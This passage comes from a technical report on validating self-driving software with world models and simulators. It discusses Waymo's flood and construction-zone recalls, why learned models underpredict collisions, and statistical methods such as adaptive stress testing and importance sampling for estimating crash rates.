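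NVIDIA has also combined the two methods by training a version of OmniDreams to repair NuRec's images. This version starts from the faulty image instead of random noise. The reconstruction supplies the shape of the street, and the generative model removes blur and floating fragments. If a developer has already reconstructed a scene, this keeps more of the recorded evidence than generating everything from the first image. The repaired parts are still guesses wherever the cameras recorded nothing.

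### Speed and computing cost

Generating video takes much more computing power than rendering a finished reconstruction. On one NVIDIA GB300 processor, OmniDreams takes 1.29 seconds to generate 0.53 seconds of driving video for four cameras, or about 2.4 processor-hours for every simulated hour. Simulating a billion miles at 30 miles per hour would occupy more than 9,000 of these processors for a year, not counting the computing needed to run the driving software. Developers therefore have good reason to run most of their tests without generated images and to use world models only for selected scenes.

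With 16 processors, the same four-camera chunk takes 0.15 seconds, faster than real time. The speed comes partly from using only two noise-removal steps and partly from using a smaller network to convert the compressed video back into images. In a test with one camera, this smaller network worsened the FVD from 24.8 to 45.4, and a vehicle detector's score on the resulting images fell slightly, from 0.400 to 0.376. A developer who checks only the slow version's images but runs tests with the fast version has not checked the images that the policy receives.

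*ZYT-World* goes further and removes the noise in a single step. This makes its generator 107.7 times faster than the 40-step model it learned from, while its main measures of image realism stay within 11% of that model's. The complete system produces four frames a second for all seven cameras on two processors. *ZYT-World* calls this real-time, but its training clips have ten frames a second, and at that rate ten seconds of driving would take 25 seconds to generate. That is fast enough if the simulator can pause the policy between frames, but not for testing the car's actual computer, which normally has to run at full speed.

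### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, about ten weeks after Waymo showed its simulated flood, one of its empty cars drove into a real flood on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

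Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May. While it developed a permanent remedy, it used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that in November the company paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and blocked traffic.

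The second recall concerned freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars failed to recognise signs for a closed ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and had updated all of them by the 29th.

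*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes after the update, between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It issued a new recall of 4,488 vehicles, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the remedy was still in development. Waymo said these closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

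Waymo could simulate a flood in February, and its car drove into one in April. Neither recall report mentions simulation, so it is unclear from them whether the world model failed. Waymo may never have simulated deep water on a fast road. It may have simulated this with unrealistic water, so that the software stopped in the simulator but not in San Antonio. The simulated car may have driven into the water without the test counting this as a failure, which could easily happen if the motion program treats a flooded road as a dry one. Or engineers may have found the problem and not yet fixed it. Of these explanations, only unrealistic water would be an error in the generated images.

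The February videos are equally weak evidence that Waymo's cars could handle floods. They show that the model can generate a flooded street, but not how many versions of it Waymo tested or what counted as a pass. The scene was also set in a cul-de-sac, whereas the recall concerned faster roads. To test the defect, engineers would have had to vary the speed limit and the water depth together. Waymo's announcement describes controlling scenes with words but not setting the depth in centimetres, and it does not show whether a request for 30 centimetres of water produces that depth.

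Different kinds of simulator might have found these failures. In San Antonio, the car detected the water but then made the wrong decision. Engineers could test that decision in a simple hand-built simulator, without generating any images, by giving the planner a flooded lane as input. In Phoenix, the software did not recognise the closure signs, and finding that fault in simulation requires realistic signs. In *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*, the Chinese publication 具身研习社 (2026) similarly distinguishes faults of perception from faults of priority. It suggests using world models to turn each real failure into a set of scenes with different speeds, cone positions and surrounding traffic, and then testing the repaired software in all of them.

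Waymo could also test the simulator by recreating the 13 construction-zone entries from the spring and the 11 from the autumn, running the software version in use at the time, and counting how many of the failures recur. Even if all 24 recurred, the simulator could still miss up to about 12% of such failures, by the same calculation as for death-free miles. The true uncertainty would be larger, because seven of the entries happened in one area on one day.

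## Why learned models show too few collisions

A driving world model will often generate a video in which nobody crashes, even when it is given an image taken half a second before a real accident and the path the car followed. A safety test that relied on the video would miss this failure. One main cause is that dangerous moments in the training recordings almost always end safely, so the model learns to generate safe endings. The other is that human drivers rarely do what a faulty driving policy might do, so the model must predict the consequences from little data.

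A simulator can add collisions to ordinary driving and also remove them from dangerous situations. Learned traffic models collide far too often, but many of those collisions come from accumulated position errors, so they do not show that a model will produce a crash when the situation really leads to one.

### Dangerous moments that end safely

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls the first cause survivorship bias. Crashes are rare, and the drivers and safety operators who record the data resolve most conflicts before they become serious.

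A model can show few crashes and still be accurate. Suppose other cars cut in closely 1,000 times, and the human driver behind brakes in time in 999 of those cases. A model that shows one crash in 1,000 cut-ins is accurate for human drivers. But if the policy under test fails to brake, many of the same cut-ins will end in a crash. To predict those crashes, the model must have learned that braking prevented them in the recordings, which contain almost no examples of drivers failing to brake.

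Software that turns recorded scenes into dangerous ones can have a similar problem. *CounterScene* (2026) shows scenes in which a following car had kept a safe distance. When the researchers used earlier methods to try to generate a collision, the car either kept its distance again or wandered unrealistically. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the methods fail.

### Half a second before impact

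The Wisconsin researchers measured the bias with 100 dashcam videos of real accidents involving the recording vehicle. They tested two published world models, Vista and GEM, and their own "neutral world model", whose training data also included accident videos. Each model generated a 25-frame video from one image and the recording vehicle's path, with no information about how other road users would move. The researchers started the predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. People who did not know which model had made each video then judged whether it contained a collision.

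Predicting a safe outcome can be reasonable two seconds before impact, because the other driver might still brake. But in the last half second, even full braking at 8 m/s² shortens the distance a car covers by only 1 metre.

| Test | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real collisions shown, starting 0.5 s before impact (100 scenes) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collisions in calm clips from the accident dataset (50 clips) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
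| False collisions in nuScenes, a set of routine drives (100 clips) | At most 1% | At most 1% | At most 1% |

These were the best results for Vista and GEM. From earlier starting points, they showed even fewer of the collisions. Both models are from 2024 or 2025, and the study did not test newer ones such as OmniDreams or the Waymo World Model.

The researchers sorted the videos without a collision into four groups. The examples below come from two scenes, one in which a van crossed the road and one in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead. The last column lists ways a developer might detect each error.

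| How the video avoided the crash | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The ego vehicle left its given path | GEM brought it to a stop before it reached the van | Compare the motion in the video with the given path |
| The gap stopped closing, or the scene froze | Vista made the car ahead keep pace | Easy for a frozen scene, hard for a car that keeps pace |
| The other road user changed speed or direction | GEM made the car ahead accelerate away | Difficult, because a real driver might do this |
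| The other road user vanished | Vista made the van disappear | Track each object and flag sudden disappearances |

The most common error for both models was the ego vehicle leaving its path. This error and the gap ceasing to close accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes. A developer could therefore catch many of the missed collisions by checking whether the simulated car did what the policy commanded.

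These results apply most directly to world models that predict the traffic themselves. If a separate program supplies the other vehicles' positions, as in AlpaSim, the video model only has to draw them in the right place. The neutral world model did this fairly well when the researchers gave it dangerous paths for other road users. For every metre a path departed sideways from the recording, vehicles in the video moved about 0.96 metres and pedestrians 0.84 metres. The program that supplies the positions still has to produce realistic crashes.

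### Training on accident videos

The neutral world model's training data included 6,194 clips of crashes, along with routine driving. The researchers repeated clips with turns to balance the data, after which crashes made up 41% of the training examples. They also changed the training loss to give extra weight to the areas of the image containing other road users. An ordinary loss weights every part of the image equally, so the road, buildings and sky dominate the loss, and an error in a small pedestrian has little effect on it.

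Accident videos are a plausible reason for the improvement from about 10% to 86%, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. Vista and GEM also differ from the neutral world model in other ways, and the researchers do not report what share of collisions an otherwise identical model shows when trained without accidents.

The model might also have learned simply that dashcam footage tends to end in a crash. The calm clips from the accident dataset test this because they look similar to the accident clips. The model showed a collision in only 8% of them, so it was responding to more than the style of the footage. But these clips came from before the danger began, so a model could do well on them and still turn every near miss into a collision. A harder test would use clips of near misses, in which a driver just avoids a crash.

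### Choosing whether to brake

The researchers also used the models to choose between driving plans. A model generated a video of each plan, and a scoring program rated it for safety, progress and comfort. The test used 200 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark in which two driving policies had proposed different plans and only one had succeeded. Choosing with Vista gave an average NAVSIM score of 0.637, and choosing with the neutral world model gave 0.783. Always picking the better plan would have given 0.959. The failed plans all scored below 0.2, so choosing at random would have given between 0.48 and 0.58, not much worse than Vista.

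The researchers then tried the method on images from a real van. In six trials, a person drove the van at about 2 to 4 m/s while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a cart. The trials included snow, different clothing and crossings from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial, they selected five moments before the dummy began to cross and five while the driver was responding to it, for a total of 60. At each moment, the models had to choose between continuing and braking, and the human driver's choice counted as correct.

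| Stage | Correct choice | Vista | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing (30 moments) | Continue | 100% | 90% |
| During the crossing (30 moments) | Brake | 30% | 100% |

Vista's predictions favoured continuing in most cases, even when the dummy was entering the van's path. In one example, continuing scored 0.75 and braking 0.59 with Vista's predictions, compared with 0.06 and 0.98 with the neutral world model's predictions for the same image. The neutral model's three mistakes all came at the last selected moment before the dummy moved, when its predictions led to braking too early. Braking early is the safer mistake here, but it suggests that the model may show too many collisions when danger is close but has not yet developed.

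Moments within a trial show almost the same scene, so the 60 moments are not 60 independent tests. The results are strong evidence of a difference between the two models in this situation, but six low-speed trials can't show how reliable either model is in general.

### One real collision in 1,000 clips

A model that is good at choosing whether to brake can still be useless for estimating a crash rate. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 clips of ordinary driving, and exactly one of the situations really leads to a collision. The neutral world model has an 86% chance of showing it. With a false collision rate of 1%, the expected number of collisions is

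0.86 × 1 + 0.01 × 999 ≈ 11

With a rate of 8%, it is

0.86 × 1 + 0.08 × 999 ≈ 81

The estimated crash rate would be 11 or 81 times too high. Vista has a 9% chance of showing the real collision and a false collision rate of 2%, so it would produce about 20 collisions and usually miss the real one. A total that is too high can therefore hide that the model shows too few of the real collisions.

At the human crash rate used earlier, about one in eight million eight-second clips contains a reported crash. If 1% of simulated clips contained a false collision, there would be about 80,000 false collisions for each real one.

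The developer could subtract the false collisions, but would have to know their rate precisely. One false collision in 100 test clips is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 5%, which would mean between 2 and 50 false collisions in the example.

The model can still help to rank actions in a single dangerous scene. If continuing would cause a crash and braking would avoid it, the model will produce a crash 86% of the time for continuing and far less often for braking, as long as its false collision rate in such scenes is anywhere near 8%. Ranking two good policies over ordinary driving is much harder. If one policy would crash once in 1,000 clips and the other twice, the model will produce about 81 collisions for the first and 82 for the second, but chance alone would typically change each count by about 9.

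### Actions that human drivers rarely take

The second problem is that the policy under test may do things no recorded driver did, and adding accident videos does not fully solve it. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) noted that recordings of expert drivers are heavily biased and contain few safety-critical moments. A world model trained on them has many examples of a driver slowing down behind a stopped lorry, but almost none of a driver accelerating towards it.

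Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform using data produced by another. It works only if the recorded drivers sometimes took the actions that the new policy would take in similar situations. If they never did, the data has an action-coverage gap, and the estimate depends on how the model extrapolates.

Researchers who train driving policies from recordings face the same gap. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) explains that many training methods discourage the policy from taking unfamiliar actions, because the model may be wrong about them. A safety test can't avoid those actions, since they may be what makes the policy dangerous.

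The recordings can also mislead the model about actions that human drivers take often. Suppose a hedge hides a side street from the front camera, and a car comes out of it in 10% of approaches. The human driver can see over the hedge, slows down when a car is coming and otherwise keeps going. In the recordings, no car comes out when the driver keeps going. The model will therefore generate an empty junction for a policy that always keeps going, even though that policy would meet a car on the road in 10% of approaches. More recordings from the same drivers would strengthen this error.

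According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026), when a driver's choice of action carries information about the world that the model lacks, predicting from that action is not equivalent to predicting what would happen if someone imposed it. In the hedge example, the driver's choice reveals whether a car is coming. A developer could fix this by adding a camera that sees over the hedge, or by collecting data in which the car's actions do not depend on hidden traffic. Collecting such data is safe only in simulation or on a closed track.

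The model may also learn that other drivers will make room. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes this problem in planning software that predicts how others will respond to each possible ego manoeuvre. The software can become too aggressive because its predictions implicitly rely on other drivers yielding or adapting to avoid a crash.

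The way software searches through predictions can make this optimism worse. In an example from Villaflor and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and another gives 6 or 4. The second has the higher expected reward, 5 against 0, but a program that looks for the single best predicted future will choose the first because it could give 10. In driving, such a program plans as if it could choose how the traffic responds. The researchers therefore trained separate models for the ego vehicle and its surroundings, and selected the plan whose worst predicted outcome was best. In a validation run, the developer should likewise make sure the policy cannot select a favourable response from the traffic.

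### Replaying a near miss with a different action

Developers often want to know whether new software would have handled a recorded near miss better. A world model can fail at this even if its predictions are generally realistic, because it usually receives only the images from before the new action begins. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a red car comes out of a side street after that point. When they changed the ego vehicle's path, the model generated a plausible street without the red car, which removed the hazard the developer wanted to test.

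No recording shows what would have happened if the ego vehicle had acted differently, so the researchers used the CARLA simulator, where they could rerun the same scene with a different ego action. The predictions of two world models of different types did not match the second run.

To fix this, the researchers take the images recorded after the action begins, estimate the distance to each pixel and project the visible parts into the new camera view. The world model fills in only what the original camera did not capture. This restored much of the missing evidence without retraining. But as in log replay, the researchers assume that other road users move exactly as before, so they limit the method to roughly the first second after the action changes.

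### ReSim adds dangerous driving from CARLA

In *ReSim* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Chitta and colleagues tried to close the action-coverage gap with data from CARLA, a hand-built simulator. They trained a world model on about 4 million clips of online driving videos, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA. About half of the CARLA clips contained dangerous driving. In these, a rule-based driver drove normally for one second, then a different program took over for four seconds and either turned off course, forced a lane change, or disabled the brakes and applied full throttle to hit the car ahead.

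The researchers also used CARLA's record of collisions and other violations to train a separate network to score the resulting videos. They tested ReSim with and without the CARLA clips.

| Test | Vista | ReSim without CARLA clips | ReSim | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the given path in 540 Waymo recordings (lower is better) | 1.89 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.58 for real videos |
| Average score of the chosen plan in 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes (higher is better) | 59.2 | 69.7 | 74.1 | 94.2 for the better plan every time |

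The CARLA clips reduced the deviation by 27% and raised the planning score by 4.4 points. Much of ReSim's advantage over Vista therefore came from other differences. In the planning test, Vista also scored videos with a different method. *BranchDrive* (2026) points out that a wrong decision in such a system can come from the predicted video, the score or the comparison between actions. The gap between Vista and ReSim therefore doesn't measure video accuracy alone.

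The paths in the Waymo test came from human drivers, so the result does not show how well ReSim handles dangerous actions. To test those, the researchers collected 600 answers from 15 people who compared videos from Vista and both versions of ReSim. The full version received the most votes for realism and for following the given path. People can judge whether a car leaves the road as instructed, but not exactly what would have happened next.

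Yang and colleagues have shown that training on dangerous driving in a simulated town can improve a model's predictions for real streets. But the examples cover only a few crude mistakes, not subtler ones a real policy might make, such as braking half a second late or hesitating in the middle of a junction. The other road users are CARLA's programmed traffic, so their responses can't teach the model how a human driver reacts to such mistakes. None of the tests measured how often ReSim shows a collision that really happened.

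Accident videos have nearly the opposite strengths. They contain real human reactions, but only to what the recorded drivers did, and researchers must estimate the cars' paths from the images. Combining the two kinds of data might reduce the weaknesses of each, but neither study tested this.

### The physics of an impact

A model that shows a collision can still get its outcome wrong. Cars may pass through each other or speed up after hitting something. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, found that most tests of world models measure image quality but not whether the physics is right.

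Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, built a test that measures physics in collisions between two vehicles. The main set contains 300 crashes simulated in CARLA and 44 real ones. Their software estimates each vehicle's position and speed from the generated video, then compares the quarter-second before impact with the quarter-second after. One measure is the change in total momentum:

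J = ‖Σ mᵢvᵢ(after) − Σ mᵢvᵢ(before)‖ / Σ mᵢ‖vᵢ(before)‖

where mᵢ is the mass of vehicle i and vᵢ its velocity. If a car travelling at 10 m/s hits an identical stationary car and both move on at 5 m/s, momentum is unchanged and J is 0. If the first car keeps its speed and the second moves off at 3 m/s, momentum has appeared from nowhere and J is 0.3. Another measure records any increase in kinetic energy, which should not happen in a crash.

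The researchers tested eight general video models. Four appear here, along with the reference videos and the effect of further training on crashes. OmniDreams is based on a later version of Cosmos-Predict2.

| Videos | Momentum error | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reference crashes | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Cosmos-Predict2, large version | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Veo 3.1 (116 crashes only) | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Cosmos-Predict2, small version | 0.89 | 0.86 |
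| Small version after further training | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| SkyReel | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Even the reference crashes have an error of 0.31, largely because speed is hard to measure from video. For simulated crashes, the momentum error was 0.08 using CARLA's own records and 0.27 using the software's analysis of the videos.

The scores also mix bad physics with missing collisions. A video in which the vehicles never make contact automatically receives the worst score, 1. A model that left out half the collisions but showed the rest as well as the reference videos do would score about 0.65 for momentum and 0.63 for energy, which is close to the result for the large version of Cosmos-Predict2. That version's scores could therefore come mostly from missing collisions, mostly from bad physics, or from both.

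The definition of contact adds another uncertainty, because the software counts a contact between two ordinary cars if their centres stay within about 6 metres of each other for three frames. Cars passing in neighbouring lanes can meet this condition. If neither changes speed, momentum is conserved and the video scores well, even though the crash is missing. Chen and colleagues do show clear violations of physics in individual videos, such as one from Veo 3.1 in which two vehicles almost stop on impact and then accelerate again. But a developer who wants to know how often a model leaves out a collision needs to count those cases separately.

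Further training on crash videos, with penalties for physical errors, brought the small version of Cosmos-Predict2 closer to the reference, but the model still fell well short. The test did not measure whether the model had started adding collisions to ordinary driving.

A developer who only counts collisions can end the run at first contact. Errors after that point matter for estimating injuries and further crashes, such as when an impact pushes a car into oncoming traffic. For those estimates, the developer can pass the vehicles' speeds and positions at contact to a hand-built physics model that has conservation of momentum programmed in rather than learned from video.

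## How simulator errors distort failure searches and crash-rate estimates

A reviewer can spot a missing collision in a single video, but much smaller simulator errors can also change a safety verdict. This is because a rollout contains hundreds of steps and the relevant failure may occur in only one run in a million. The effect of these errors depends on whether the developer is searching for crashes or estimating how often they occur.

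### How small errors add up over a rollout

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If a real van driver has a 3.00% chance of starting to brake in the next tenth of a second, the simulated driver has a 2.99% chance, and everything else is identical, the distance is 0.0001.

Now suppose this distance is at most e at every step, and that reality and the simulator start from the same scene with the same policy. After one step, the two distributions still share at least 1 − e of their probability. At least the same fraction of the shared part survives each later step, so after H steps at least (1 − e)^H is left. Runs in the shared part end the same way in both worlds, so the failure probabilities can differ only through the rest:

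|P(failure in reality) − P(failure in simulation)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H ≤ H · e

Lobel and Parr (2024) use this argument in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. At ten steps a second, a 30-second rollout has 300 steps. With e = 0.0001, the failure probability can be wrong by up to 300 × 0.0001 = 0.03. That is 30,000 times as large as the target if the developer wants to show that the policy fails in at most one run in a million. To guarantee an error no larger than the target, e would have to be about 3 in a billion.

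Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches the limit. In a driving version of this case, no real driver ever swerves into the ego vehicle, but a simulated driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so at every step. After 300 steps, about 3% of simulated runs have ended in a spurious failure. If the real and simulated drivers' behavior is reversed, about 3% of real runs end in a failure that the simulator misses. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from such cases that a tighter analysis of the same error can't help, so improvement has to come from how developers train the simulator.

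This is a worst case, because many differences have no effect on crashes and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, if every simulated tree has slightly different leaves from the real one, the distance is 1, the largest possible value, but the policy may drive exactly the same way.

The bound applies equally to hand-built simulators. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) gives one exact acceleration for each situation, whereas real drivers' accelerations vary over a continuous range. The distance between the two is also 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about IDM traffic. An engineer who trusts such a simulator is judging that its differences from real traffic don't matter for the test.

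A developer can instead consider the error in the final result directly, as in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023), whose method also covers learned simulators. If 3 million simulated runs produce no failure, the failure probability in the simulator is at most one in a million with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for death-free miles. The real failure probability is then at most one in a million plus α, where α is the most by which the real probability could exceed the simulated one. More runs without a failure lower the simulator's bound but not α, which has to come from real-world evidence.

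That evidence takes many measurements. According to *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), if researchers compare a simulator with the real system in N randomly chosen situations, the largest difference they find is an upper bound for at least a share 1 − ε of all such situations, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N. Bounding the difference in 99.99% of situations with 95% confidence therefore takes about 30,000 comparisons. The difference in the remaining 0.01% could be any size, and a policy could encounter one of those situations in up to 3% of its 300-step rollouts.

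A proof of safety in a simulator also holds on the road if simulated and real paths always stay close enough in position and timing. In their test-track study, Fremont and colleagues concluded from the gaps between these paths that the simulator was not accurate enough to transfer such a proof.

### Why failure searches find the simulator's faults

Failures of a good policy are so rare that random testing wastes almost every run. Adaptive stress testing instead uses an algorithm that learns which disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in sensor readings, make the policy crash. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) describe the method in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm*. At each step before a crash, the algorithm receives the reward

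log P(disturbance | current state)

The logarithm of a disturbance's probability is close to zero if the disturbance is common and very negative if it is unlikely. The algorithm receives 0 when it causes a crash and an infinite penalty if time runs out without one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a crash has the highest total.

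However, the probabilities come from the simulator. Suppose the policy can crash in two ways. In the first, a pedestrian stops in the road and steps back, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 both in the simulator and in reality. In the second, a programming fault makes a simulated car ignore the ego vehicle during a lane change, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the simulator but never happens on the road. The total log-probabilities are −13.8 for the first crash and −9.2 for the second, so the search reports the second.

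A simulator that is accurate on average can still cause this problem. Suppose there are 100 kinds of crash, each with a real probability of one in a million. The simulator is right about 98 of them, but makes one a hundred times too likely and another a hundred times too rare. The search ranks the exaggerated crash first and the understated one last, so an engineer who examines the top ten results will see the first and probably miss the second.

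*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) acknowledges that the failures found by search algorithms may never happen in reality, and reports a recommendation to use several simulators. This helps with programming faults, which usually differ between simulators, but not with an unrealistic driver model that the simulators share.

Newer methods generate many different failures instead of searching for the most likely one. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models to do this. In a simple hand-built simulator, an ego vehicle crossed a junction while another car approached from one of four directions. The ego vehicle measured the other car's position and speed with random errors, and the diffusion model generated sequences of 23 such errors that might cause a crash. The researchers ran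 each sequence in the simulator, selected those that brought the cars closest together, trained the model on them and repeated the process.

They also ran hundreds of millions of random simulations to find out which crashes the simulator produces without guidance. In the table, coverage measures how much of the variety in those crashes the generated crashes captured.

| Other car comes from | Random runs that crashed | Generated runs that crashed | Coverage |
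|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.34% | 80% |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 90% |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 43% |
| East | 0.0092% | 1.60% | 78% |

For the south, random testing needed 707 million runs to find 1,028 crashes, whereas about one in five generated runs crashed. The gain for the north was only about sixfold. For the west, the generated crashes captured less than half the variety, so an engineer who relied on them could miss failures that the simulator can produce.

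The crashes from random testing, which the researchers call the "true" failure distribution, show only how the system fails in that simulator. The researchers set the size of the sensor errors to get a reasonable number of failures, and a real sensor's errors might cause different ones. A few of the crashes that the diffusion model did not reproduce involved abnormal steering after the collision, which may be a simulator fault. A model that perfectly reproduces a simulator's failures will also reproduce those caused by simulator faults.

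Developers can unintentionally exploit simulator errors when they choose between policies. If they test many versions and keep the one with the fewest crashes, they may select one whose real failures the simulator misses. Vincent and colleagues show that selection causes problems even in a perfect simulator. If each of 20 policies gets a safety bound with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 64%. Their correction for multiple comparisons accounts for this effect of chance, but not for simulator errors.

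### Confirming failures in a better simulator

One way to remove spurious failures is to search for failures in a fast simulator and check them in a more detailed one. Replaying the same disturbances in the detailed simulator often doesn't reproduce a crash, because small differences between the simulators can turn it into a near miss. Koren and colleagues therefore use the crash from the fast simulator as the starting point for a second search in the detailed one.

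The second search begins near the end of the crash found in the low-fidelity simulator, where the car and the pedestrian are already close together. Once the algorithm finds a crash from there in the high-fidelity simulator, it moves the starting point back and searches again, until it reaches the beginning of the scenario. If it moves back five times in a row without finding a crash, it rejects the original crash as spurious. The algorithm rejects many spurious failures early, when the simulated runs are still short.

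The researchers tested this with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. The car followed a modified Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) that treated a pedestrian in the road as another vehicle. In each comparison, they simplified the low-fidelity simulator in a different way.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Direct search: steps in the better simulator | Two-stage search: steps in the better simulator | Two-stage search: steps in the cheap simulator |
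|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 (44.1%) | 25,600 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 (28.5%) | 57,200 |
| No filter to smooth the sensor readings | 44,800 | 18,600 (41.5%) | 112,000 |
| No lidar-based perception | 135,000 | 6,330 (4.7%) | 100,000 |

The two-stage search took 56% to 95% fewer steps in the better simulator than a direct search, but it also had to run steps in the faster simulator. Without the smoothing filter, it saves time overall only if a step in the faster simulator takes less than about 23% as long as one in the better simulator. This is easy to achieve when the better simulator renders images. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, the second stage found a crash after 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours, or about 9 seconds a step. The researchers did not run a direct search there, but at that speed, one that needed 44,800 steps,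 as in two of the simpler tests, would have taken more than four days.

Reusing the neural network from the low-fidelity search reduced the computation further, to as little as 6.1% of what the direct search needed. But in other trials the reused network found no failure where a new one did. Koren and colleagues recommend trying the reused network first and training a new one if it finds no failure.

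*Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) describes a search algorithm that passes information in both directions between a low-fidelity simulator and a high-fidelity one. The algorithm returns to the low-fidelity simulator when it reaches unfamiliar situations, and it uses high-fidelity results to correct what it learned there. At the end, it checks every failure in the high-fidelity simulator. Early in the search, it found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search in one simulator, but the advantage disappeared as both searches learned more. The test used a 16-square grid, and the low-fidelity simulator ignored puddles that slow movement. The method handles only a limited number of distinct states, so the result is weak evidence of how much computation it would need for real traffic.

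A two-stage search can also miss failures. A crash that depends on a lidar fault may have no counterpart in a simulator without lidar, and a search that starts from that simulator's crashes is then less likely to find it. Koren and colleagues warn that this bias could make failure rates estimated with this method much too low.

### Estimating crash rates with importance sampling

The technique of making dangerous events artificially common and then correcting the crash rate is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of run x under the normal traffic model and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. The estimate from n runs is

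crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σᵢ crash(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where crash(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q reduces the weight of runs that the developer has made artificially common.

For example, suppose another car cuts in closely in 1 of 10,000 normal runs, the policy crashes in 1% of those cases, and nothing else causes crashes. The crash rate is one in a million, and a developer would need about 50 million normal runs to see 50 crashes. If the developer makes the cut-in happen in half of all runs, 10,000 runs will produce about 5,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes, so the developer needs 5,000 times fewer runs. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is again one in a million.

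The altered simulation must still be able to produce every crash that the normal model can. If it never includes a pedestrian stepping into the road, the estimate leaves out crashes of that kind. If it produces those crashes far too rarely, most sets of runs will contain none, and the estimate will usually be too low.

Real traffic is harder than this example because dozens of vehicles make choices many times a second. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) presents a solution. Simulated vehicles normally followed probabilities that the team had derived from recorded driving. At each dangerous moment, the software identified the most threatening vehicle and its most threatening manoeuvre, and a neural network set the probability of that manoeuvre while all other vehicles continued to drive normally.

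Training such a network is difficult because almost nothing that happens in ordinary traffic affects whether a crash occurs. The researchers therefore removed the time steps in which no manoeuvre would have made a significant difference and connected the remaining ones. In a test on a two-lane road, this removed 99.78% of all steps. The network's reward depended on how much it reduced the random variation in the crash-rate estimate.

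The choice of training runs also affected the crash rate, which was too low when the network learned from runs that it controlled itself. If the network stopped producing a certain kind of crash, its training runs would no longer include that crash, so further training would not correct the omission. The researchers avoided this by collecting the training runs with a fixed rule that chose the threatening manoeuvre 1% of the time.

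In the two-lane test, each run covered 400 metres. Normal simulation needed 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while the new method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, the number of runs needed fell from 1.7 million to 1,800. The weighted results also matched normal simulation on the types and severity of crashes, although crashes were about 20,000 times more common in the altered runs.

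The researchers then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for normal testing. But they replaced the detailed traffic model with a simpler one based on the IDM for these tests, because even the accelerated method would otherwise have required about 10,000 test loops. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not cover its sensors' ability to detect other vehicles.

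### A wrong frequency stays wrong

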